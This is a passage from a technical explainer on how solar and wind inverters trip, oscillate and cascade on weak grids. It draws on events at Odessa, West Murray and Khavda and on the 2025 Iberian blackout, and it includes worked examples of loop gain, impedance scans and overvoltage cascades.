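The overvoltage trips resembled the false frequency readings. In a recording from the Canyon 2 Fire, the voltage rose above 140 percent of its normal peak for one millisecond. PRC-024-2 lists an instantaneous trip at 120 percent, but NERC had based that limit on conventional relays, which filter the voltage and calculate an effective value. Some inverters compared single unfiltered samples with the same limit.

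Suppose that the voltage spikes to 140 percent of its normal peak for one millisecond at the top of an otherwise normal wave. The effective value over the whole cycle rises by about 6 percent, well within the normal range. A conventional relay would not act, but an inverter that compares single samples with the limit would trip.

Some manufacturers said that the trip protected the inverter from damage. NERC and WECC point out that the circuit breaker needs at least two to three cycles to open, by which time such a voltage spike is long over. Surge arresters, which divert spikes to earth, are meant to provide that protection.

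A spike can also briefly push current backwards through the inverter into the solar panels. One manufacturer's inverters treated this reverse current as a major fault and needed a manual reset. After the Canyon 2 Fire they stayed off for an average of 81 minutes, and after the 2018 events they stayed off until the next day. According to several manufacturers, the current does not harm the inverter, and panels can usually withstand it.

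Loss of synchronism is a more direct failure of the phase-locked loop. When the voltage is badly distorted or nearly zero, the loop may be unable to find an angle that fits. Some inverters then opened their circuit breaker and waited five minutes before restarting. A brief loss of synchronism does no direct damage, so NERC and WECC recommend that the inverter keep the last good angle, continue injecting current at that angle, and resynchronize when the fault clears. If the grid's angle has moved in the meantime, the current will be at a somewhat wrong angle for a few cycles, but opening the breaker would stop the current for five minutes.

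Plant controllers caused a slower problem by delaying recovery after voltage dips. A large solar plant has many inverters and one central controller that sets their combined output. Grid operators often limit how fast that output may rise so that other generators can adjust. During a voltage dip, each inverter stops following the plant controller and responds to its own measurements. When the voltage returns, the inverter starts to restore its output, but then the plant controller takes over again and applies the normal limit to the rest of the recovery. An inverter that could recover in half a second can therefore take minutes.

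Each controller works as its designer intended here, and the problem is how they hand over control. The plant controller holds the inverters back, but the two controllers do not keep disturbing each other through the network, so this is not a control interaction as defined earlier. One owner fixed the problem by changing the plant controller, and that plant recovered much faster after the Angeles Forest fault than in previous events. The owner also wanted to eliminate momentary cessation but was still waiting for the regional planner's approval.

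### Whether one plant's response caused another's

Most of these losses look like responses to a common cause. The plants were often far apart, up to 200 miles from the fault at Odessa, and the same fault disturbed the voltage at all of them. This explanation fits even though many separate protective functions were involved, because each responded to the voltage at its own inverter.

The loss was also larger when the fault was more severe. At San Fernando, a one-phase fault led to a loss of 205 megawatts, and a three-phase fault in the same place three minutes later led to a loss of 1,000 megawatts. Sunlight and the number of plants had hardly changed, but a three-phase fault lowers the voltage much more. This is consistent with a common cause, but it doesn't rule out a cascade, because a cascade also grows when its first loss is larger.

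Frequency offers better evidence. One plant's trip can cause another through frequency only if the frequency reaches a setting at which plants trip. The lowest frequencies in the events in the table were between 59.8 and 59.9 Hz, far above any such setting. The inverters that tripped at 57 Hz during the Blue Cut Fire tripped because of the distorted wave, not because other plants had disconnected.

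Voltage is harder to rule out, because a plant that stops injecting current during a dip also stops supporting the voltage around it. The voltage at a neighbouring plant, which would otherwise have stayed just above 90 percent, might then fall below that threshold and cause that plant to stop too. NERC did not test this in its Blue Cut simulations, because it gave all the plants the same settings and changed them together. Testing it would mean keeping some plants injecting current and checking whether others still stopped.

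Some evidence suggests that a chain of effects inside individual plants can trip inverters. Many solar plants contain capacitors that raise the voltage on their internal cables while the inverters are producing power. During a fault, the inverters stop injecting current, but the capacitors stay connected. When the fault clears, the grid voltage returns before the inverters resume injecting current, so the capacitors may make the voltage inside the plant overshoot and trip the inverters.

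If this explanation is right, momentary cessation by the inverters as a group later causes them to trip, in a small cascade within the plant. NERC and WECC observed the pattern at several plants but said its causes were poorly understood and called for detailed simulations. Network companies did not see the overvoltage at the plants' connection points, which suggests it did not spread to neighbouring plants.

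The Palmdale Roost fault also set off a chain of automatic control actions at distant locations. Low voltage caused the converters of a direct-current link between the Pacific Northwest and Southern California to stop transmitting power temporarily. This changed power flows across the western grid and lowered the voltage on the lines between Oregon and California. An automatic scheme then switched equipment on those lines to support the voltage. Both controls worked as designed, and this was not a trip cascade because the link's response did not trip any generator. But NERC and WECC warned that planners had probably not adequately studied how these actions combined with momentary cessation at solar plants.

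The Angeles Forest fault led to events at a gas-fired power station that resembled those at Little Barford in 2019. One gas turbine tripped on low fuel pressure while its controls were reducing power, and the output of the station's steam turbine then fell by half over 19 minutes. Such sequences within one station are not evidence that solar plants tripped one another.

### Two faults at Odessa

After San Fernando, NERC and WECC concluded that outreach alone was not an effective way to prevent abnormal behaviour. The owners of some plants with fairly new inverters could have changed the settings but had not. Two similar faults near Odessa in western Texas, 13 months apart, provide a rough test of that conclusion. The figures for the second come from *Odessa Disturbance 2* (2022), a presentation by ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid.

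| | 9 May 2021 | 4 June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating fault | Failed surge arrester at a gas-fired power station | Fault in a lightning arrester on the 345-kilovolt network |
| Lowest reported voltage at 345 kilovolts | 72% of normal | 71.4% of normal |
| Solar power lost | 1,112 MW | 1,709 MW |
| Power lost at thermal stations | 192 MW | 851 MW |
| Total generation lost | 1,340 MW | 2,560 MW |
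| Lowest frequency | 59.817 Hz | 59.700 Hz |

The first event was mostly unsurprising. NERC had sent its two alerts in 2017 and 2018, and its detailed guidelines, published in 2018 and 2019, covered loss of synchronism, overvoltage trips and restart times. NERC and Texas RE found that the owners and operators of the affected plants mostly knew of the guidelines but were not following them.

NERC and Texas RE traced the trips largely to the lack of binding requirements. PRC-024 required owners to document their relay settings, and auditors checked the documents, not how the plant behaved in a fault. Several owners could not say what equipment their settings protected, only that the settings complied with the standard. Some manufacturers also built limits into their inverters that tripped the plant even when the voltage at its connection point was within the standard's no-trip range. No standard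 required owners to report such trips or gave grid operators clear authority to order corrections. NERC and Texas RE recommended a mandatory ride-through standard and detailed simulations of every new plant before it connects.

Between the two faults, the grid operator, ERCOT, was following up on the recommendations, according to *Inverter-Based Resources (IBR) Update* (Woods, 2022), a presentation by an engineer at Texas RE. ERCOT had also detected further solar losses of around 100 megawatts or more between June and December 2021. ESIG, an association of energy engineers, reports that ERCOT had increased its efforts to find the root causes of inverter trips and possible ways to correct them. This work improved knowledge of the problem, but it does not show that owners had changed their settings by June 2022.

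The second fault lowered the voltage by almost the same amount as the first, but the solar loss was 54 percent larger, with fourteen plants losing output. Any changes owners had made between the two faults were not enough to prevent the larger loss.

The recommendations may still have had an effect. Solar capacity in Texas was growing fast, so the second fault may have affected more plants, and the two faults may have distorted the voltage differently. Thirteen months is also a short time to diagnose a plant, obtain new software and get changes approved. A fairer comparison would look at the same plants in both events and separate those whose owners had followed the recommendations from the rest.

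The response to the false frequency readings shows that a voluntary change can work. One manufacturer had to add one delay, and it did so on nearly all its inverters in CAISO's area within 14 months of the Blue Cut Fire. Voluntary advice seems much less likely to solve the remaining problems, which involved several protective functions, different manufacturers and many owners. Some older inverters could not do what NERC recommended, and an owner who changed the settings paid for the work while the whole grid benefited.

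After the second Odessa event, the Texas television station KVUE reported that a solar inverter had tripped and caused "a cascade of power loss across West Texas". According to ERCOT, the arrester fault came first, which makes a common cause more likely for the solar loss, though some plants may also have affected others. The highest voltage ERCOT recorded was 110.2 percent of normal, near Del Rio, just above the level at which many inverters stop injecting current. If the loss of some plants raised the voltage there, the higher voltage could have made other plants stop injecting current, but a single maximum reading cannot show what caused the rise.

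The frequency fell to 59.7 Hz, closer to causing further losses than in the earlier events but still 0.4 Hz above the level at which general load shedding starts in Texas. It took 80 seconds to return to 60 Hz. ERCOT called on 1,116 megawatts of demand reduction from customers who had agreed to provide it.

After the second event, NERC and Texas RE called on the industry to act immediately, and mandatory standards eventually followed. Before the standards came, a fault in southwest Utah in April 2023 led to the loss of more than 900 megawatts of solar power.

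## Oscillations between control loops

In Australia's West Murray region, the voltage has repeatedly oscillated between 7 and 20 times a second, once for 45 minutes and sometimes with no fault or switching on the network. Feedback causes such oscillations. Renew Economy's *Voltage oscillations* compares them to the whistle heard when a microphone picks up the loudspeaker's sound. On a grid, the voltage is the signal fed back, and many inverters measure and change it at the same time.

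### How a correction becomes a new disturbance

An inverter's current flows through the lines and transformers between the plant and the rest of the grid. These have impedance, which is the change in voltage produced by a given change in current. The inverter therefore alters the voltage it is measuring, and so do its neighbours:

1. A disturbance changes the voltage at a group of plants.
2. In each inverter, the phase-locked loop measures the angle of the voltage and a voltage controller measures its size.
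3. The controllers adjust the inverter's active and reactive current.
4. The currents from all the plants flow through the same grid impedance and change the voltage at every plant.
5. Each inverter measures the new voltage, which now includes its own correction and those of its neighbours, and adjusts again.

The change in step 4 is larger on a weaker grid. *Consideration of Control-Loop Interaction in Transient Stability of Grid-Following Inverters* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the angle between the inverter's voltage and that of the distant grid. If the inverter sends only active current, the angle is arcsin(X × i / U), where X is the grid's impedance, i the current and U the grid voltage, each as a fraction of its rated value. At full current and normal voltage, the angle is 6 degrees on a strong grid with X = 0.1 and 30 degrees on a weak one with X = 0.5. On the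 weak grid, any adjustment of the current moves the angle that the phase-locked loop tracks.

An error in the phase-locked loop's angle estimate also disturbs the voltage control. Sun, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Decoupled LVRT Control Strategy for Transient Voltage Stability Enhancement*, studied inverters that supply extra reactive current when the voltage falls below 90 percent. With their settings, an inverter sending full active current at 80 percent voltage should supply reactive power equal to 16 percent of its rating. By their formulas, it supplies 54 percent if its angle estimate is 30 degrees behind the true angle. If the estimate is 30 degrees ahead, it absorbs 26 percent, which lowers the voltage when the inverter should be raising it. Sun, Diao and colleagues put the time scale of the phase-locked loop at around 100 milliseconds, close to that of the voltage changes,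 so the two processes cannot be treated separately.

### Gain and delay

The feedback's gain and delay determine whether an oscillation grows. Suppose a plant responds to a 1 percent fall in voltage by raising its reactive current by 2 percent of its rating. If the grid is weak enough that this raises the voltage by 0.6 percent, the gain is 0.6. Suppose also that the correction takes 30 milliseconds to arrive. If the voltage is oscillating with a period of 60 milliseconds (16.7 Hz), it has swung to the opposite side by then, and the correction pushes it further that way. With one plant, each push is only 60 percent as large as the swing that caused it, so the oscillation dies away.

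Adding a second, identical plant at the same point raises the gain to 1.2. Each swing is then 20 percent larger than the last, and the oscillation's amplitude doubles in about 0.11 seconds. Doubling the grid's strength would bring the gain back to 0.6.

Similar control speeds make this worse because the corrections arrive together. If the second plant's delay were 15 milliseconds instead of 30, its correction would arrive a quarter of a cycle after the swing, so it would neither add to the first plant's push nor cancel it. In this simple model, the oscillation would then shift to a slightly higher frequency and shrink by 23 percent every 15 milliseconds, with the grid and the strength of both controllers unchanged.

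The delay also partly determines the frequency, so slow controls produce slow oscillations. Engineers have observed oscillations at 0.1 Hz, one cycle every ten seconds, in solar plants once their output reached a certain level. *Analysis of 0.1-Hz Var Oscillations in Solar Photovoltaic Power Plants* attributes them to the communication delay between the plant controller and its inverters and to feedback through the grid. High output contributes by making the voltage more sensitive to reactive power, so a plant that is stable in the morning can begin to oscillate when the sun is strongest.

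### The impedance test

Engineers can test for this kind of instability without knowing how the manufacturer programmed the inverter. In a simulation, they add a small voltage ripple at one frequency after another and record the current that results. The ratio of voltage to current is the impedance at that frequency. Shah, Lu and Modi (2024), in *Identifying Potential Sub-Synchronous Oscillations Using Impedance Scan Approach*, define the loop gain as

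L(s) = Z_g(s) / Z_i(s)

where Z_g is the impedance of the grid seen from the plant, Z_i is the impedance of the inverter, and s stands for the frequency of the ripple. A ripple in the voltage changes the inverter's current by an amount that depends on Z_i, and that current flows through Z_g and produces a new ripple. One trip around the loop multiplies the original ripple by −L. If L equals −1 at some frequency, the ripple comes back with the same size and timing and sustains itself.

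L has a size and a direction, which represents timing, so its values at all frequencies trace a curve on a plane. Under the Nyquist criterion, the inverter and grid are unstable together if the curve encircles −1 clockwise. This version of the test assumes that the grid is stable without the inverter and that the inverter is stable on an ideal grid with zero impedance. In the example above, L at 16.7 Hz is −0.6 with one plant and −1.2 with two, so adding the second plant makes the curve encircle −1.

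A weak grid raises the ratio because its Z_g is large, and a second identical plant at the same point doubles the ratio by halving Z_i. If the grid's impedance is smaller than the inverter's at every frequency, the curve cannot reach −1 and the pair is stable.

When many plants connect at different points, L becomes a table of numbers that describes how a current at each plant changes the voltage at every other plant. The table has at least one row and one column per plant. Below about 100 Hz, each ripple also produces a second ripple at another frequency, which doubles both dimensions, so five solar farms need a ten-by-ten table. Shah and colleagues call the procedure impractical for a real grid because filling in the table takes so many slow simulations.

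A common shortcut is to test each plant against a simplified grid consisting of a resistance and an inductance. This can show that a plant is unstable by itself on a weak grid, but it cannot reveal interactions with neighbouring plants because the simplified grid does not include them. Shah and colleagues instead measured one plant against the rest of the grid, including all the other plants, and calculated whether disconnecting that plant would make the oscillation better or worse damped. They repeated this "reversed" test at each plant of interest.

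Even the reversed test covers only one set of conditions at a time. Sunlight, reactive power and line outages all change the impedances, so an untested combination may still be unstable. One scan took Shah and colleagues two to four hours for a plant tested alone and two to four days in the full grid model.

### Why a large disturbance needs a different test

The impedance test also assumes the ripples are small. It can show whether an inverter will stay steady once it has returned to a steady state after a fault, but not whether it will return to one. During a fault, an inverter may reach its current limit or switch to another control mode, and its response is then no longer proportional to the disturbance.

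Sun and colleagues describe one way an inverter can lose synchronism with the grid. A short circuit some distance away largely cuts the inverter off from the main grid's voltage, so the voltage it measures comes mostly from its own current flowing towards the fault. The phase-locked loop adjusts its angle estimate to match this voltage, but the voltage's angle advances with the inverter's current, so the estimate runs further and further ahead until relays clear the fault. A fault at the plant's terminals disturbs the angle less, because the voltage is almost zero and the loop has little to follow.

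Zhang and colleagues examined how the speeds of an inverter's control loops affect its recovery. They considered the phase-locked loop, a grid-side voltage control, and a DC-link control, which adjusts active current to keep the voltage steady on the capacitor between the panels and the transistors. Five linked equations describe the three loops. When one loop is 7 to 8 times as fast as the next, the slower loop can be analysed as if the faster one had already settled, which leaves at most two equations at a time.

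When the phase-locked loop is fast and the DC-link control is slow, the danger comes from the DC-link control. An inverter that sends no reactive current can deliver at most U² / (2X). With X = 0.5, this maximum equals the rated power at normal grid voltage and falls to 81 percent of rated power if the grid voltage drops by 10 percent. Once the inverter passes this maximum, increasing the current reduces the power delivered. If the panels keep supplying more power than the inverter can pass on, the capacitor's voltage rises and the DC-link control increases the current, which reduces the delivered power further.

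In one simulation, the phase-locked loop ran at 15 Hz and the DC-link control at 2 Hz. The inverter recovered from a voltage dip lasting 0.16 seconds but became unstable after one lasting 0.17 seconds. An impedance test of the grid after the dip would give the same result in both cases, because the grid and the controls are identical. Relays normally clear transmission faults in about half that time, so this inverter would have had a comfortable margin unless a relay or breaker was slow.

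Zhang and colleagues found that the interaction between the two loops makes recovery harder, and that unstable voltage often causes what might look like simple loss of synchronism. A faster phase-locked loop helps the inverter survive a jump in angle, while faster DC-link control helps it survive a change in power, so no single setting is best for every fault. A fast phase-locked loop also produces larger false frequency readings, like those that tripped Californian inverters in 2016.

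Experiments that connected control hardware to a simulated circuit confirmed the analysis. The grid studied had only one inverter and an ideal voltage source, so the ratio of 7 to 8 does not show how different the speeds of two neighbouring plants need to be.

### Texas, Xinjiang and Scotland

The best-known early case involved series capacitors, which grid companies install in long lines to cancel part of the lines' inductance and let them carry more power. The capacitor and the inductance exchange energy at a natural frequency. If the capacitor cancels a quarter of the total inductive effect on a 60 Hz grid, that frequency is 60 × √0.25 = 30 Hz. Resistance normally damps this oscillation, but the controls of some wind turbines respond to it by adding energy, as if the turbines had negative resistance.

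In October 2009, a fault in south Texas disconnected a line and left wind farms connected to the grid only through a line with series capacitors. Oscillations at roughly 20 to 30 Hz grew quickly and damaged turbines and capacitors before protection bypassed the capacitors. Engineers later changed turbine controls, and ERCOT began to require studies of generators that an outage could leave connected only through such a line.

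The 2015 case in Xinjiang, in western China, showed that these oscillations can occur without series capacitors. The controls of wind farms connected entirely through inverters caused oscillations at about 20 to 40 Hz on a weak grid near the city of Hami. The oscillations reached a coal-fired power station hundreds of kilometres away, where they matched a frequency at which the long turbine shafts naturally twist. Three large generators there were the first equipment to trip, disconnected by protection against shaft damage.

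The Scottish grid oscillated at about 8 Hz in August 2021, in bursts lasting less than a minute, and oscillations returned in the summer of 2023. The first West Murray oscillations had a similar frequency but may have had a different cause, since very different combinations of delay and gain can produce the same frequency.

### West Murray: one oscillation fixed, another found

West Murray covers parts of north-west Victoria and south-west New South Wales. It has plenty of sun and wind but is far from large synchronous generators, so its system strength is low. In pv magazine Australia (2020), an engineer said that inverter-based plants there may "fight with each other" over the voltage after a disturbance and so sustain the oscillation.

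According to AEMO's *West Murray Zone Power System Oscillations 2020-2021* (2023), simulations showed in 2019 that the loss of one transmission line could set off sustained oscillations of 7 to 12 Hz. Staged tests on the network later that year confirmed the oscillations. Shah and colleagues date the first incident to 2018 and attribute it to five solar farms, which Renew Economy names as Karadoc, Bannerton, Wemen, Gannawarra and Broken Hill.

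Ordering the plants to produce less power did not reduce the oscillation enough, so AEMO had to limit the number of inverters that were switched on. Lowering output was probably not enough because an inverter at low output still measures and corrects the voltage, which adds to the loop gain. By April 2020 the plants had new control settings, which AEMO had developed with them and the local network company, Powercor. Further staged tests showed that the oscillations now died away, and AEMO lifted the limit.

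On 20 August 2020 a different oscillation appeared, at about 19 Hz. An incorrectly set relay had tripped a line that had no fault, and an automatic scheme disconnected wind farms producing 184 megawatts. The Wemen solar farm also tripped unexpectedly. AEMO's response included switching off Wemen's vector-shift protection, the type that had disconnected small British generators a year earlier. Monitoring then showed that the oscillations also occurred when nothing on the network had changed.

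The table lists six of the events, as recorded at the Red Cliffs substation. The voltage swing is the difference between the highest and lowest values, as a percentage of normal voltage.

| Date | Frequency | Largest swing | Duration | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2020 | 19 Hz | 0.65% | 30 seconds | Wemen and two wind farms had tripped |
| 25 May 2021 | 16.5 Hz | 2.2% | 12 minutes | Line to New South Wales out of service |
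| 29 July 2021 | 18 Hz | 0.9% | 85 seconds | Murraylink, the direct-current link to South Australia, disconnected |
| 11 August 2021 | 16.5 Hz | 0.85% | 45 minutes | Evening; Wemen and Bannerton producing almost no power |
| 16 November 2021 | 18 Hz | 1.94% | 37 minutes | Transformer near Wemen out of service |
| 28 December 2021 | 20 Hz | 1.95% | 137 seconds | Wemen producing no power |

AEMO did not consider these swings an immediate threat to the grid, but it warned that undamped oscillations could trip or damage equipment and might worsen as more inverters connected. The oscillations occurred even though the region had by then gained some synchronous condensers, rotating machines that strengthen the grid without producing power.

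After the November event, AEMO allowed only 38 percent of the inverters at Wemen and Bannerton to run while the transformer was out of service. It saw no significant oscillations under this limit. Both transformers were back in service on 25 November, and oscillations returned in December.

### Why the source was hard to find

When a network's voltage oscillates, every plant on it shows the same oscillation in its own output, whether the plant is helping to cause it or only responding. AEMO tried to find the source by elimination. The oscillations continued when it put a voltage-regulating device at Horsham into manual mode, which held the device's output constant, and when Murraylink was disconnected. During the outage of the line to New South Wales, they appeared only on the Victorian side, which suggested that the source was in north-west Victoria.

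Wemen's role was harder to determine. There seems to be strong evidence that Wemen was responsible for the oscillation on 11 August 2021, when the voltage there swung by about 5 percent, compared with less than 1 percent at nearby Karadoc, and the oscillation stopped as Wemen switched off its inverters. But on three other occasions the oscillation occurred while Wemen was disconnected, partly tripped or producing no power.

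The two findings are compatible if the oscillations depend on the combined gain of many inverters. Wemen's inverters could have kept the gain above the limit on the evening of 11 August, and inverters at other plants could have done so on other days. AEMO also observed that the oscillations were distinctly smaller, though still present, when fewer solar inverters were running. When several plants cause an oscillation together, removing them one at a time can wrongly rule out every one of them.

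AEMO also compared reactive power with voltage at each plant. A plant that is damping an oscillation supplies more reactive power when the voltage is low and less when it is high. If the two rise and fall together, the plant is probably adding to the oscillation. They rose and fell together at Wemen for most of the August 2021 event, but at Bannerton the relationship kept changing. Yatpool, another solar farm, seemed a possible source in several events, but it was not operating when the oscillation first appeared in August 2020.

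Knowing which plant began to oscillate first might have helped, but the recorders at the solar farms did not all use the same satellite clock. One cycle at 18 Hz lasts 56 milliseconds, so a 28-millisecond clock error makes two plants that oscillate together appear to oscillate in opposition. The customer demand data were five-minute averages. Demand rose at about the same time as some of the oscillations, but AEMO found no consistent link.

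AEMO had still not established a clear cause when it reported in February 2023. Shah and colleagues, two of whom worked at AEMO, then applied the impedance test to the three solar farms where the swings had been largest. They found that the controls of a few plants had a poorly damped resonance near 17 Hz, which became unstable under a certain operating condition. Under that condition, some plants also raised the grid impedance for a neighbouring plant, which strengthened the oscillation. The West Murray oscillation therefore involved both a fault within individual plants and a control interaction between them.

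At one solar farm, the resonance appeared in weak sunlight. This fits much of AEMO's record, in which 23 of the 26 start times listed for October 2021 to January 2022 were before 9 a.m. or after 4 p.m. But six of the eight oscillations AEMO lists from periods without Murraylink began between 10 a.m. and 3:30 p.m. Clouds could explain some of these, or more than one combination of plants and conditions may produce nearly the same frequency.

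The result also depends on accurate models from the manufacturers. Shah and colleagues warn that engineers who adjust a simulation until it reproduces an oscillation may identify the wrong source, because different adjustments can reproduce the same recording. The impedance test reduces this risk by showing how close each plant is to instability, but it cannot correct a model that omits a relevant control.

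### Measurements that help

Better recordings would narrow the search. pv magazine's *Entso-E outlines tools for spotting instability in renewables-heavy grids* describes two main kinds of recording device. Phasor measurement units measure the size and angle of the voltage at many places with a common time stamp, so operators can compare plants. Point-on-wave recorders record the voltage wave itself, sampling it many times per cycle.

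Recordings of the original wave matter because a summary of it can mislead. An instrument that reports 50 times a second can correctly represent oscillations only up to 25 Hz. A 33 Hz swing in the voltage would appear in its data at 17 Hz, which could lead an engineer to look for a resonance at the wrong frequency. A real 17 Hz swing would also appear at 17 Hz in the summary, but on a 50 Hz grid it appears in the original wave as components at 33 and 67 Hz.

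In West Murray, AEMO built a tool that saves high-resolution data whenever the voltage at Red Cliffs oscillates, and the network companies installed recorders with satellite clocks around Wemen. ENTSO-E called for common data formats and for software that detects oscillations in real time. After detecting an oscillation, the operator still needs a model or a deliberate test to decide which plant to switch off.

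### Suspicion of small-scale solar

A newer Australian case may be harder to measure. *Mysterious voltage oscillations* (Parkinson, 2026) reported on 1 December that unexplained oscillations could delay plans to run the grid without synchronous generators, and that rooftop or other small-scale solar was the suspected cause.

Small inverters could plausibly be the source. They are numerous, many share the same manufacturer's settings, and those that regulate voltage could add up to a high loop gain, as identical large plants do. The German 50.2 hertz problem had already shown how much rooftop capacity can share one setting. But the West Murray record is a reason for caution. Large solar farms could equally explain an oscillation that comes and goes with the sun, and a large plant could make the voltage oscillate on a local network where rooftop inverters only respond to the change. Synchronised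 recordings from local networks, or a change of settings in one district while the rest of the grid stays the same, would be much stronger evidence than the time of day.

### Khavda: from oscillation to mass disconnection

The West Murray oscillations caused little loss of supply, but a renewable energy complex at Khavda in western India lost 8,963 megawatts on 13 May 2026 after oscillating for about six minutes. Business Standard's *Inside the Khavda power grid scare* reports the findings of an expert committee appointed by the power ministry.

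At 14:02:39 a line between two neighbouring states tripped, and the voltage dip put plants at Khavda into ride-through mode. The complex then raised its output by about 300 megawatts, and at 14:03:47 its voltage began to oscillate at around 0.45 Hz. The swings grew for nearly two minutes, or about 50 cycles, before the voltage fell far enough to trigger ride-through again, as it did in several more dips.

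At 14:09:31 the voltage fell to 680 kilovolts, on a network designed for 765, and stayed there for about five seconds. The plants raised their reactive power from about 145 to 900 megavars. Twenty seconds after the fall began, the voltage had climbed to 894 kilovolts, 17 percent above normal. Plants and the lines that carried their power away tripped on high voltage. Seventeen lines disconnected in about 16 seconds. The frequency of the national grid dropped to 49.39 Hz, and relays disconnected customers in several regions.

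The committee found that the inverters responded too slowly and switched badly between their low-voltage and high-voltage modes, so they kept supplying reactive power when the voltage was already too high. It recommended more lines, synchronous condensers and grid-forming inverters. Adani Green Energy, one of the companies at the complex, replied that its plant complied with the grid rules and that stability also required adequate grid strength. The two explanations overlap, because the same slow response produces a larger overshoot on a weaker grid.

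The final trips look like a cascade driven by voltage, but the origin of the oscillation is less certain. It began just after output increased, as the 0.1 Hz oscillation at the solar plants did, which suggests feedback through the inverters' voltage controls. But synchronous generators in distant regions can also swing against one another at less than 1 Hz, and AEMO found such a swing, at 0.75 Hz, alongside the faster oscillation in West Murray. If generators were swinging this way in India too, the inverters may have followed the swings at first and begun to drive them only when they started switching in and out of ride-through.

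## Cascades of overvoltage trips: the 2025 Iberian blackout

At 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025, a relay disconnected a transformer near Granada in southern Spain. Twenty-seven seconds later, all of mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, ENTSO-E's page on the European operators' investigation, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Generators in Spain tripped because the voltage was too high, and losing them raised it further, whereas in South Australia and Britain a shortage of power had lowered the frequency until more generators tripped.

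### How losing a generator can raise the voltage

When a plant that absorbs reactive power trips, the voltage around it rises. Suppose the voltage on part of a 400-kilovolt network is 432 kilovolts. Three plants there absorb 60 megavars each, and losing any one raises the voltage by 3 kilovolts. Their relays trip at 434, 437 and 440 kilovolts. If a fourth, similar plant breaks down, the voltage rises to 435 kilovolts and trips the first of the three. The voltage then climbs to 438, 441 and 444 kilovolts as the three plants trip in turn. If the fourth plant had been supplying reactive power, its loss would have lowered the voltage and the others would have stayed connected.

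Lightly loaded lines can start the same process. A line's capacitance produces reactive power whenever the line is live, and its inductance absorbs more as the current grows. The net amount a line produces is roughly

Q = B × V² − X × (P / V)²

where V is the voltage in kilovolts, P the power in megawatts, and B and X are constants of the line. With B = 0.0004 siemens and X = 30 ohms, a line carrying 600 megawatts at 400 kilovolts produces 64 megavars and absorbs 68, so the two nearly cancel. At 300 megawatts it absorbs only 17 and has a surplus of 47. Connecting an identical line beside the first, so that each carries 300 megawatts, gives a surplus of 94 megavars. A higher voltage adds to the surplus, because the amount produced grows with the square of the voltage.

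Load shedding works well against falling frequency because it reduces the shortage of active power that causes the fall. In an overvoltage cascade, it also reduces the current on the lines and disconnects motors and transformers that absorb reactive power. If relays disconnect half of the 600 megawatts in the example, the single line's reactive balance rises by about 51 megavars. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid the American research institute EPRI to write, warns that load shedding can make an overvoltage worse.

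Location also matters more for voltage than for frequency. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) points out that voltage depends mainly on the local balance of reactive power, while a frequency disturbance spreads quickly across a whole grid. A distant plant with spare power can therefore help with a falling frequency but can do little about a high voltage in Andalusia.

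### Two oscillations and the measures against them

Spain was exporting about 5 gigawatts that morning, and solar plants in the south-west were sending power across the country. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, which summarises the October 2025 factual report by ENTSO-E's expert panel, the voltage began to vary more from about 9:00. Shortly after 10:30, it briefly approached 435 kilovolts in part of the 400-kilovolt network.

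From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage oscillated at 0.63 Hz, mainly in Spain and Portugal. The panel traced this oscillation to unstable inverter controls in one area of southern Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final report of 20 March 2026. A slower oscillation, at 0.21 Hz, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22. It was a known pattern in which generators in distant parts of Europe swing against one another.

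According to Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, the Spanish and French operators followed their common protocol by reducing the flow from Spain to France, connecting more lines inside Spain, and switching the direct-current link between the two countries to fixed-power mode. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that they connected 11 lines. These measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, as the line formula predicts when more lines share less power.

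The oscillations also lowered the voltage at times, so the Spanish operator disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. It had not reconnected all of them when the voltage rose again.

Switching the direct-current link to fixed-power mode may also have mattered later, because the link kept exporting power from Spain while Spain was running short. According to a presentation by EPRI (2025), the link had previously emulated an alternating-current line. In that mode, its flow would have responded to the widening angle between the two grids.

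### From 12:32 to the collapse

At 12:32:00 the voltage was below 420 kilovolts and the oscillations had died away. The table combines times and voltages from Modern Power Systems with figures for the lost power from Power Magazine. The voltages come from different places on the 400-kilovolt network.

| Time | Event | Change in power | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | About 500 MW | Rising |
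| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW | Rising |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Local networks draw more from the transmission grid | 317 MW | Rising |
| 12:32:57 | Transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage | 355 MW | 417.9 kV |
| 12:33:16.460 | Solar plants at one substation near Badajoz trip | 727 MW, including the next trip | 435.4 kV |
| 12:33:16.820 | Solar plants at a second substation near Badajoz trip | | |
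| 12:33:17–12:33:18.020 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip | 928 MW | Above 435 kV |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism; load shedding starts | | |
| 12:33:20.473 | Link to Morocco trips on low frequency | | |
| 12:33:21.535 | Alternating-current lines to France trip | | |
| 12:33:23.960 | Direct-current link to France trips, and the grid collapses | | |

Accounts of the blackout often say that Spain lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation by 12:33:18. That total includes the 317 megawatts of extra flow into local networks, part of which may have been a real rise in demand. Without that extra flow, the loss is about 2.2 gigawatts. Neither total includes the 500 megawatts by which the large renewable plants had reduced their output.

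The loss of generation made Spain draw power from France, which widened the voltage angle between the two grids until they lost synchronism. The Heywood interconnector in South Australia had failed in the same way. Until Spain lost synchronism with France, the rest of Europe had supported the Spanish frequency. On a grid that large, losing about 2 gigawatts lowers the frequency far too little to start load shedding. The load-shedding relays therefore began to act only at about 12:33:19, after what Gouverneur calls the point of no return.

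The panel found that load shedding worked as designed in both countries. But it was designed for shortages of generation, and high voltage was still disconnecting generators while load was being shed.

### Where operators ran out of time

Operators had been managing the voltage by hand all morning. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage, mostly on reactors and lines. It warns that such rapid switching can outpace the software that checks the state of the grid after each change.

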